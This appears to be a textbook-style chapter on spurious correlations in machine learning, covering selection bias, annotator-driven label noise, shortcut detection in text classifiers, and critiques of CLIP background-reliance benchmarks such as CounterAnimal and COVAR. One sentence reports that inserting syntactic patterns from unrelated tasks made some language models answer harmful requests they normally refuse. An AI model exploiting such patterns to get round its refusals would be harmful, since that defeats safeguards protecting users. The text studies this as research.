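Suppose that camels and cows are equally common, and that each is equally likely to stand on sand or grass. People post a typical pairing (a camel on sand or a cow on grass) with probability 0.8 and an untypical one with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 photographs, this happens:

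| Pairing | Taken | Posted | Posted, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel on sand | 250 | 200 | 250 |
| Cow on sand | 250 | 50 | 250 |
| Camel on grass | 250 | 50 | 250 |
| Cow on grass | 250 | 200 | 250 |

Among the photographs taken, half of those with sand show a camel. Among those posted, the share is

$$P(\text{camel} \mid \text{sand}, \text{posted}) = \frac{200}{200+50} = 0.8$$

With 250 posted pictures of sand, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.025. A million pictures reduce it to 0.0004, but the estimate is still 0.8.

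Dividing each count by its posting probability, as in the last column, restores the share to 0.5. This is the inverse-propensity weighting that search engines use for clicks. But the posting probabilities can't be estimated from the posted pictures alone. Their proportions of 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% would be the same if people posted everything and 80% of the animals on sand really were camels. Distinguishing these two cases requires a sample that includes unposted pictures, such as the complete camera rolls of a few photographers.

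Whether this correlation is spurious depends on how the model is used. If the model tags next year's posts on the same websites, sand should still mean "camel" 80% of the time, but that may not hold for pictures from a farm's security camera.

The origin also affects what to demand of a classifier in training. A perfect classifier would call 80% of the posted sand pictures camels and 20% of the grass pictures, because those are the right answers. Forcing it to give both backgrounds the same share of "camel" predictions would therefore introduce errors. Veitch and colleagues prove that when the label produces the input, as an animal produces its picture, a classifier that ignores the background gives the same distribution of predictions on both backgrounds among pictures with the same label:

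$$f(X) \perp A \mid Y$$

When the input instead determines the label and the correlation comes from a common cause, they derive the condition *f*(*X*) ⊥ *A*, which is not conditional on *Y*. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so a developer who assumes the wrong causal graph may discard useful information and keep the shortcut.

### When the labeller uses the background

Now suppose that people post everything, but hurried annotators look mainly at the ground. They record 60% of the cows on sand as camels and 60% of the camels on grass as cows, and make no other mistakes. With camels first, the transition matrices are

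$$T(\text{sand}) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T(\text{grass}) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is instance-dependent label noise. It is also a spurious correlation, because the share of sand pictures with the label "camel" is

$$P(\tilde{Y}=\text{camel} \mid \text{sand}) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$$

The animals themselves are unrelated to the background, so the label errors account for the whole spurious correlation between label and background. Correcting the labels removes it.

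The table of backgrounds and labels is the same as for the posted pictures, but the remedy is different. Giving more weight to rare combinations would balance the table but leave the errors in place, since 15 out of every 40 sand pictures labeled "camel" show cows. A developer could tell the two situations apart by checking a small sample of those pictures.

Testing on labels from the same annotators compounds the problem. A classifier that always recognises the animal would agree with 70% of the recorded labels, but one that ignores the animal and goes by the ground would agree with 80%, the highest score possible. Choosing between them by test accuracy would therefore select the wrong classifier.

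*Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) describes COCO photographs in which nobody could tell the person's gender, yet the caption writers agreed on one. Most of them called a person curled up in bed a woman. They may have agreed because they shared an assumption, so their agreement is weaker evidence than usual that the label is right. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) re-examined 5,413 COCO images that earlier researchers had labeled for gender using the captions. New annotations contradicted only 1.4% of the labels, but for 32.3% of the images no single gender could be assigned reliably, sometimes because the person was too small or because there were several people.

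In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied a dataset of about 25,000 tweets in which signs of African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The researchers then asked new annotators whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone. Annotators who were told the dialect said yes 33.1% of the time, compared with 42.5% for those given no extra information. Both groups judged the same tweets, so at least part of the correlation comes from how people read them.

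*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) linked harsh ratings of the dialect to annotators' racist beliefs, but found no effect of their race. But better annotation might not be enough. The tweet dataset was collected by searching for words from a list of hate speech terms, and some communities use such words among themselves without offence, so selection may have contributed to the correlation. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that models may learn a link between the dialect and abuse even from perfect labels.

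### Finding artefacts and testing reliance

A dataset can contain thousands of correlations, too many to list by hand. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for them in text classification. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that correlate with a particular label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and the pipeline measures whether the classifier's prediction changes. Finally, the pipeline uses the patterns that passed to define balanced groups of examples for retraining.

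Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The language model proposed 625 patterns, and the statistical stages reduced them to ten. BERT relied on nine of these, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, relied on six. The table shows four of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

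| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average change in the label's probability after removal | Relied on by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share over half their words | Implies | 3.18 | −13.2 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT |
| "Always" or similar, then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

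The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as proof that a model need not rely on a strong correlation. The conclusion is right, as Jia and Wu's experiment also shows, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Its average effect was larger than those of two patterns that passed on BERT, and it occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

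A model can rely on a correlation that isn't spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava count any association between a pattern and a label as spurious, and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, their pipeline flagged insults such as "idiot" as a shortcut for recognising toxic comments. Removing insults lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points, the largest effect of all, but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. Religious keywords, with an effect of about 43 points, are a better candidate for a spurious correlation, because how often they appear in abuse depends on the website and the year. Both effects are upper limits, since the rewriting often removed several patterns at once. Retraining on the balanced groups raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group of comments from 59.0% to 71.8%.

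On film reviews, the pipeline tested 13 patterns made of words like "superb" and did not find that the classifier relied on any of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment the classifier should detect. The design of the test may also explain the result, because a rewrite that deletes "superb" but keeps the review positive has to leave other praise in place, and the classifier can use that instead.

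### Adding misleading features on purpose

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, inserted misleading patterns into either 10% or 90% of the examples used for post-training, the stage that teaches a pre-trained language model to follow instructions. The tasks were arithmetic, answering questions about a document, and writing under constraints such as a tiny vocabulary. Shuieh and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and by DPO and KTO, which also use bad answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent for some of the combinations.

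| Task and pattern | Method | 10% affected | 90% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: good answers contain a certain word | Supervised | 46.6 | 46.9 |
| Documents: answers come late in the passage | Supervised | 43.9 | 32.0 |
| Documents: the good answer is always "no answer" | Supervised | 46.5 | 10.8 |
| Documents: the good answer is always "no answer" | DPO | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Arithmetic: every answer is between 1 and 5 | Supervised | 53.8 | 64.3 |
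| Arithmetic: every answer is between 1 and 5 | DPO | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Writing: only three words allowed | Supervised | 38.5 | 32.9 |

As contamination increased, accuracy sometimes fell sharply, sometimes held steady, and in one case rose by 10 points. These results differ partly because the patterns are different kinds of defect. The largest drop came from training a model to reply "no answer" nine times out of ten, which teaches it to decline questions and has little to do with a misleading feature. In the first row, a model could learn to put "was" into every answer and still be correct, so stable accuracy does not show that it ignored the pattern. The study also has no runs on uncontaminated data, so the effect of the first 10% of contamination is unknown.

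### Sentence patterns tied to topics

Grammar can also become a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech. The correlation arises because the topic is a common cause of the grammar and the kind of answer, as when a dataset's creators phrase all the geography questions one way and all the questions about books another way.

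To test this, Shaib and colleagues built a training set of 21,606 facts in which each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, and fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, on it. These are the shares of correct answers for the version with 13 billion parameters:

| Wording of the prompt | Topic's own pattern | Another topic's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
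| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same grammar | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

When questions about the same facts used another topic's sentence pattern, accuracy fell to less than half its level on the original wording. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. The model usually failed when the replacements were random words, so its success on "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is an exception. Size did not help, since the version with a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy.

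The evidence on released models is weaker. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy on prompts with synonyms was 0.69 for "in-domain" patterns and 0.36 for "cross-domain" ones. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether GPT-4o trained on these patterns. They counted a pattern as in-domain for an example if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a near-synonym, whatever the reason, so some of the gap comes from this sorting. In another test, adding patterns from unrelated tasks made some models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse.

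### Dialect and reputation

A feature is spurious only relative to a particular label and particular changes in the data. A model that guesses which region a writer comes from can use dialect, which is an effect of the label because people pick up the speech of the place where they grow up. This correlation should survive a change of topic or website, so it is not spurious relative to those changes. It would weaken if many people moved, or if writers switched to standard English for a job application. The same dialect is a poor guide to whether a tweet is offensive, because that correlation depends on who labels the tweets and how they were collected.

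This definition does not cover correlations that are reliable but harmful. Guessing a person's origin from their dialect, for example, may work reliably everywhere and still be something a company should not do. Bell and Wang found that many researchers would call such a correlation spurious because it is harmful. It seems clearer to treat harm and unreliability as separate objections, since collecting data from more environments could address unreliability but not harm.

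A source's reputation is harder to classify. Suppose a model judges whether a claim in a news article is true, and articles from respected newspapers are true more often. Careful editing causes both the reputation and the accuracy. Putting a respected newspaper's name on a false article does not make it true, so the correlation is spurious with respect to forged bylines, but it is still good evidence about next month's articles from the same newspapers. If a newspaper dismisses its fact-checkers, the correlation will fail gradually, because the newspaper will keep its reputation for some time after its editing gets worse.

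The sand under a camel adds nothing once the animal is clearly visible, but a newspaper's reputation remains informative even after the model has read the article. Reading a claim seldom settles whether it is true, so a model that ignored the source would make more mistakes on genuine articles. However, a model that uses the source may stop using the text at all, as happened with the misplaced rewards. A developer could measure how far this has gone by swapping the newspapers' names on articles whose truth is known. Whoever established their truth must not have relied on the newspaper's name, or the test would reward the shortcut.

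## Testing whether image–text models rely on backgrounds

Changing only the background of a photograph is harder than swapping the newspapers' names on two articles and leaving every other word alone. Researchers disagree about how much image–text models such as CLIP rely on backgrounds. Some have compared photographs of the same species in different places, some have removed the backgrounds, and others have generated new ones. Their results for one CLIP model imply that backgrounds reduce its accuracy by anywhere from about 1 to about 24 percentage points.

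### Easy and hard backgrounds

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the CounterAnimal dataset because existing tests mostly used variants of ImageNet. CLIP models do well on those variants, which target the weaknesses of classifiers trained on ImageNet, but a model trained on web captions may have learned different shortcuts.

Wang and colleagues collected recent photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They discarded unclear pictures, including those in which the animal was largely hidden or filled less than half of the frame, and labelled each background by hand as snow, grass, sky and so on. They then used a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to classify each animal into one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Where accuracy on a class varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they kept the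 photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background as the "hard" group. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Polar bears, for instance, are easy on snow (97.6% correct) and hard on grass (70.9%).

This model's average accuracy across the classes fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. The table shows some of the other models. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-bigG are vision transformers of increasing size, and the last column gives the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

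| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B, 2 billion pairs | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B, 2 billion pairs | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
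| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, more strictly filtered | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B, 2 billion pairs | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| Classifier, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models and better-filtered data make CLIP less reliant on backgrounds, but that more data alone does not. They also concluded that ImageNet classifiers are more robust than CLIP to these particular backgrounds.

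In the table, training on five times as many pairs did not narrow the gap. The benefit of larger models depends on the measure. They make fewer mistakes on both easy and hard photographs, which narrows the gap, but they still make almost twice as many on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues' conclusions held when they used another measure, which compares a model's accuracy on hard photographs with what its accuracy on easy ones would predict.

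### What else differs between the groups

Wang and colleagues argue from CounterAnimal that the background caused the drop in accuracy. They measured accuracy on photographs in which *B* happens to be grass and interpreted it as accuracy under the intervention do(*B* = grass). The two are equal only if the photographs in the hard group are otherwise like those in the easy group.

Often they are not. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are easy on snow and hard on grass, but both animals are white in winter and brown in summer. The season is a confounder:

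background ← season → coat colour → prediction

A model that ignored backgrounds could still fail on a brown Arctic fox. Behaviour can also make an animal harder to recognise for reasons other than the background. Flamingos and pelicans are easy on water and hard against the sky, where they are usually flying and have a different outline. Lions and cheetahs are hard in trees, where branches may cover part of the animal.

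The way the groups were selected also adds to the difference in accuracy between them. Suppose a model recognises 60% of otters on each of four backgrounds, and we test it on 100 photographs per background. By chance alone, the highest and lowest of the four measured accuracies will differ by about 10 points on average, enough for otters to be included in the dataset. Testing other models on the same photographs doesn't fully remove this problem, because most models have difficulty with a blurred or oddly posed otter.

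Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which gave them a second dataset. The table shows the gap between easy and hard photographs in percentage points.

| Model | CLIP chose the groups | ResNet-50 chose the groups |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the first groups) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (chose the second groups) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
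| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

Each model used to choose a dataset's groups has a gap 10 to 12 points larger on that dataset than on the other. The ImageNet transformer also does better than OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size on the first dataset but slightly worse on the second. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different shortcuts, which is plausible. But these results also mean that neither dataset can establish whether CLIP or ImageNet models rely more on backgrounds in general.

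They also checked whether the easy backgrounds are more common on the web by counting backgrounds among the 100 closest matches to each class name in LAION-5B, a collection of web images. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 classes they list, which supports their explanation. The hard background was more common for Arctic foxes, ptarmigans and five other classes. However, frequency alone doesn't show whether a background helps a classifier. It helps only if it distinguishes one class from others, and grass is the easy background for 15 of the 45 classes.

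Another experiment in the same paper avoids these problems because the researchers assigned the backgrounds themselves. They gave each of nine object classes its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures, fine-tuned CLIP on them, and tested it with other colours. Contrastive fine-tuning was no better than ordinary supervised training at preventing the model from relying on the background colour, even when the captions named it. The experiment shows that CLIP can learn to rely on a background, but it doesn't measure how much CLIP relies on the backgrounds in web pictures of animals.

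### Removing the background

If the groups differed only in their backgrounds, removing the backgrounds should close the gap. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this with a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in a photograph. They cut out one object, placed it on plain grey and enlarged it to fill the picture.

For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. For two models trained on strictly filtered data, it stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 and about 6 for a larger ViT-H/14. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be inherently harder, by about 8 to 10 points.

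The same procedure worked well on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, where the background was known to be the problem. Removing the backgrounds raised the ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 83.6% to 96.0%. Bad masks are therefore unlikely to be the only reason the gap in CounterAnimal remained.

The method has two weaknesses. From each photograph's cut-outs, Rubinstein and colleagues kept the one to which CLIP gave the highest probability of the correct label, which could favour a piece of background that suggests the right answer. This seems to matter little, since only five of the cut-outs chosen from 100 Waterbirds pictures were not the bird, and on CounterAnimal a rule that did not use the label left a similar gap of 8.8 points. The enlargement is a more serious problem because it removes differences in the animals'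 size along with the background, so some of the 6.5-point reduction may be due to size.

An unchanged gap also doesn't show that a model ignores backgrounds, because backgrounds can cause errors in both groups. Rubinstein and colleagues tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input and keeps the background in the picture. The gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.4% on the easy photographs and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the hard ones. They used the correct label to choose the outline, which probably accounts for part of that rise.

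### Sorting the errors by their source

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined which parts of unedited photographs supported CLIP's answers. Their method groups similar patches of an image into clusters, blocks the model from using each cluster in turn, and measures how far the image's similarity to the predicted label falls. This produces a map of the regions that matter most. If the map for a wrong answer overlapped more with the background than with the object, they counted the error as background-driven. For the other errors, GPT-4o judged whether the predicted and correct categories look alike.

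OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background-driven shares were almost the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gap mostly has other causes.

These must be shares of the errors, not of the photographs. The same analysis puts 60.4% of cases on CounterAnimal down to confusion between similar categories, which is more than the proportion of photographs that the model got wrong in either group. Converting them gives

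$$0.321 \times 6.23\% \approx 2.0\%, \qquad 0.466 \times 7.26\% \approx 3.4\%$$

Background-driven errors therefore affect 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones. This relative increase is considerable, and it is hard to see from the nearly equal shares of errors. But it accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates, so the conclusion still holds when errors are counted as a percentage of photographs. If the background had caused all the additional errors and the maps had detected them, its share of errors in the hard group would have been about 35%.

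The ranking of CLIP's answers fits the idea that similar species are the main difficulty. Wang and colleagues also measured how often the correct name was among a model's top five guesses. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, this was 96.1% on easy photographs and 93.2% on hard ones, a gap of 2.9 points, compared with 15.1 points when only the top guess counts.

### Replacing the background

Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, a dataset in which they did change the backgrounds. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to place each object in 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track. The accuracy of the same ViT-B/16 fell by an average of 23.78 points, to 52.2%.

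The loss varied widely between classes. Chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes lost little or nothing, while alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live by streams) lost more than 50 points. It also depended on the model. The smaller ViT-B/32 dropped about 80% on barn spiders, compared with about 20% for the ViT-B/16 on the same pictures.

This result can be consistent with the same researchers' seemingly opposite finding on CounterAnimal, because an effect can be large without explaining a particular gap. COVAR includes some settings that an animal would never occupy, such as a living room for a great white shark. CounterAnimal compares places where people have photographed the animal, such as grass and roads for hyenas. CLIP could cope with most changes between realistic settings but fail when the setting is impossible for the animal.

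The maps may also miss errors that the background causes. A classification depends on which label scores highest, whereas each map explains the score of one label. Suppose that a jaguar stands on grass, and that the contributions to each label's score simply add up (the numbers are invented):

| Source of the score | "Jaguar" | "Cheetah" |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 20 | 19 |
| Grass | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 22 |

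The model answers "cheetah" but would have answered "jaguar" without the grass. Most of the score for "cheetah" still comes from the animal, so the map highlights the animal and the error counts as a confusion between similar species.

COVAR gives some evidence of such misses. Replacing the backgrounds raised the error rate from about 24% to 47.8%. According to the maps, 15.6% of the errors after the change were background-driven, or 7.5% of all pictures. Across ImageNet as a whole, the share is 9.1% of errors, which would have been about 2% of pictures before the change. By this measure, background-driven errors account for only about 5 of the additional 24 points, although Agarwal and colleagues meant to change only the background. Either the maps miss most of the background's effect or the editing damaged the pictures in other ways.

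### What editing changes besides the background

Agarwal and colleagues told Emu2 to edit only the background, but the model may still have altered the animal. Slight smoothing could remove the scales that distinguish one lizard from another, while a chimpanzee would remain recognisable. The classes with the largest losses are small animals with fine markings, so the uneven results could reflect damage to these details as well as reliance on backgrounds.

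Changing the setting can also add new objects. ImageNet has classes for couches and freight cars, so if Emu2 adds a couch to a living room, the answer "studio couch" correctly names something in the picture. The lighting and shadows may no longer match, and the combination of object and setting may be unlike any photograph in the training data.

Some results suggest that the models rely on the background. On railway tracks, their most frequent predictions included "bullet train" and "freight car", neither of which is among the 33 classes. Blurred details alone are unlikely to make a model mistake slugs and hens for trains. The barn spider pictures are also useful evidence, because a picture that one model still classifies correctly must contain a recognisable spider.

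Agarwal and colleagues also made the object smaller by extending the picture around it. Another procedure generated new viewpoints. The table gives the results for the ViT-B/16, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Version of COVAR | Accuracy (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) | Background-driven share of all pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
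| Also cropped | 54.8 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Also a new viewpoint | 26.1 | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| Also a smaller object | 25.0 | 33.9 | 25.4 |

They conclude that a change of viewpoint does not increase reliance on the background, since the share of errors driven by the background barely changes. But the number of these errors per picture increases by about two-thirds, and shrinking the object more than triples it. This complicates comparisons such as CounterAnimal's, because the same grass will mislead a model more when the animal in front of it is small.

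Many researchers still use CounterAnimal with its original interpretation. For example, *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust image representations, attributes the drop partly to CLIP's use of the background.

### Misleading features in newer models

Models that answer questions about images in text may rely on other cues than backgrounds. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, searched for such cues in five steps:

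1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about real images and collected its 11,225 wrong answers.
2. GPT-4o proposed misleading features that could explain the errors, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. It kept 1,717 cases, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
3. For each case, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it.
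4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew ten pictures of each scene.
5. Yang and colleagues kept a case if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

The 124 remaining cases, each with one real image and ten generated ones that contain the misleading feature, give 1,364 questions. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all since superseded. The best scored 37.9% on the real images, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On the generated images, OpenAI's o4-mini did best with 51.5%. The same models correctly answered 64% to 85% of randomly chosen questions from the original benchmarks.

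The scores on real images are low partly because Yang and colleagues selected only questions that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly. The comparison with random questions has a similar flaw, since those questions differ in difficulty as well as in whether they contain a misleading feature. The matched pictures from the fourth step, with and without the umbrella, would be a much better comparison, but Yang and colleagues used them to select cases and not for their main results.

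Even the matched pictures allow some false positives. If a model gives the right answer half the time regardless of the feature, its scores on two sets of ten pictures will differ by 30 points or more in the expected direction about 13% of the time. With three independent models, about a third of candidates with no real effect would pass. Since 64% of the candidates passed, many of the effects are probably real, but 124 is likely an overestimate.

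Some of the cases also come from confusing similar things, like the jaguar and the cheetah, rather than from context. For example, a mannequin looks like a person, or a scarf has the texture of a stuffed toy. Replacing the background would not correct these errors.

Fine-tuning on the generated pictures raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, from 35.2% to 78.4% on real images with misleading features that were absent from training. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid shortcuts it had needed for ordinary questions. But the most obvious answer was always wrong in the fine-tuning data, so the model may instead have learned to reject obvious answers, which would mean relying on another spurious correlation. Adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data gave accuracies of 64.8% on the misleading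 images and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

Adding a warning to the prompt required fewer resources. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the real images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two percentage points.

### What an adequate test requires

The most direct test shows a model the same animal on two backgrounds, with the same pose, size and coat. Both pictures should be edited, because a comparison between an original and an edited picture includes the effect of the editing. If *a*(*o*, *b*) is 1 when the model classifies object *o* correctly on background *b*, and 0 otherwise, the quantity to estimate is

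$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_o\big[a(o, b_{\text{usual}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_o\big[a(o, b_{\text{new}})\big]$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that accuracy is 76% on the original photographs, 70% after pasting the animals into other pictures of their usual surroundings, and 52% after pasting them into unusual ones. The editing then accounts for 6 points of the drop and the background for 18. COVAR doesn't include the control with usual surroundings, so its 23.78 points combine the two effects. People should also check a sample of the edited pictures to confirm that the animal is still recognisable and that no other object should be labelled instead.

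Researchers should not choose pictures based on the answers of the models they are testing. If they need a model to find backgrounds worth testing, they can search with half of the photographs and measure the effect on the other half. This would remove the bias from selecting backgrounds whose scores were extreme by chance, but it would not remove differences in season or pose.

It also helps to cross animals with backgrounds, as *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) does with CounterAnimal's photographs. For a pair of similar species, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, it trains a classifier on photographs showing each species against only one background, then tests it mainly on photographs with the backgrounds swapped. According to the paper, any classifier that relies on the background will fail, and success requires features of the animal itself. But a failure would not prove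 that the classifier used the background. If the ptarmigans in training all stand on snow, they are also mostly white, and a classifier that has learned to recognise white plumage will fail on brown ptarmigans in the grass.

Accuracy alone does not show when a model relies on the background to get the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel because of the water around it. Painting out the bird would reveal this, since the model would still answer "water ouzel". Counting how often a new background changes the prediction is also useful, because accuracy gains on some animals can cancel out losses on others.

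The result applies to one way of using the model. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) divided CLIP's image representations into thousands of components and estimated how much each prediction would change if a component were set to zero. They found that classifying images by comparing them with text was more robust to spurious correlations than using a linear classifier trained on the same representations. In a test on skin lesions, the linear classifier relied on background features. A company that adapts CLIP with its own labels therefore has to repeat the test on the adapted model.

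The result also depends on which backgrounds are tested, just as whether a correlation is spurious depends on which changes are considered. Someone who wants to sort pictures from a wildlife camera could paste a few hundred animals into empty frames from that camera, and the same animals into ordinary web photographs. The difference in accuracy would be a better guide to the model's error rate on that camera's pictures than CounterAnimal or an image of a shark in a living room.

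## The argument that predictors built on causes are more reliable

Pasting images of animals onto new backgrounds tests a model only on those backgrounds. A guarantee that also covered untested changes would be more useful, and some researchers expect models that predict a target from its causes to provide one. This expectation is mathematically justified under certain assumptions. But on 16 real datasets, models limited to causal features did worse than models that used every feature.

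### The premises and the guarantee

In the earlier flu example, fever, an effect of flu, stopped being a useful clue once patients took paracetamol. Recent contact with infected people, a cause of flu, would still be useful, because paracetamol doesn't change how contact leads to infection. The argument for causal predictors generalises this example, and it has four premises:

- The mechanism by which the causes produce the target stays fixed.
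- The features include all the causes of the target. Anything left out must behave like noise, with a stable distribution and no relation to the recorded causes.
- The shift acts on the features and never directly on the target.
- The shift may be arbitrarily large.

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, explains that under such conditions the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error among linear predictors. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, prove a version for functions of any shape:

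$$f_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_f \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

The set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution that results from intervening to set all the features *X* to any values. The formula selects the predictor *f* with the smallest maximum error over this set, which is why statisticians call it a minimax result.

The proof is short. Let *Y* = *f*causal(*X*) + *ε*, where the noise *ε* averages zero. If another predictor *f* disagrees with the causal one at some point *a*, an adversary can set the features to *a*, and the expected squared error of *f* becomes

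$$\big(f_{\text{causal}}(a) - f(a)\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

The causal predictor's error is Var(*ε*) whatever values the adversary gives the features, so every other predictor has a larger worst-case error. The causal predictor does not use fever, because setting fever from outside breaks its link with flu.

### When the causal predictor loses

A guarantee about the worst case says little about milder changes. Suppose a website predicts the price *y* of a used boat from its length *x* and the polish of its advert *r*. In standardised units, let

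$$y = x + s\,r + \text{noise}$$

where *x*, *r* and the noise are independent and each has variance 1. The number *s* measures how strongly polished adverts go with high prices, and it equals 1 in the training data. A model trained on both features learns to predict *x* + *r*, and a model trained on length alone learns to predict *x*. On new data, their average squared errors are

$$\text{both features: } 1 + (1-s)^2, \qquad \text{length alone: } 1 + s^2$$

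| *s* in the new data | Both features | Length alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The causal predictor, which uses length alone, does better only when *s* falls below one half, so the link between adverts and prices can lose almost half its strength before that happens. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) simulated an equation of this form with *s* at 1 and at −1, and each predictor did better in one of the two cases.

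If this formula were a structural equation, the advert would be a cause of the price, and its changing effect would violate the premise that the mechanism is fixed. Adding a hidden variable, the owner's care *h*, solves this problem. Care raises the price, a polished advert is only a sign of care, and *s* is the correlation between the advert and care. Then *y* = *x* + *h* + noise, the error with length alone is always 2, and the error with both features is 3 − 2*s*. Including the advert therefore reduces the error only when *s* is above one half, the same threshold as before.

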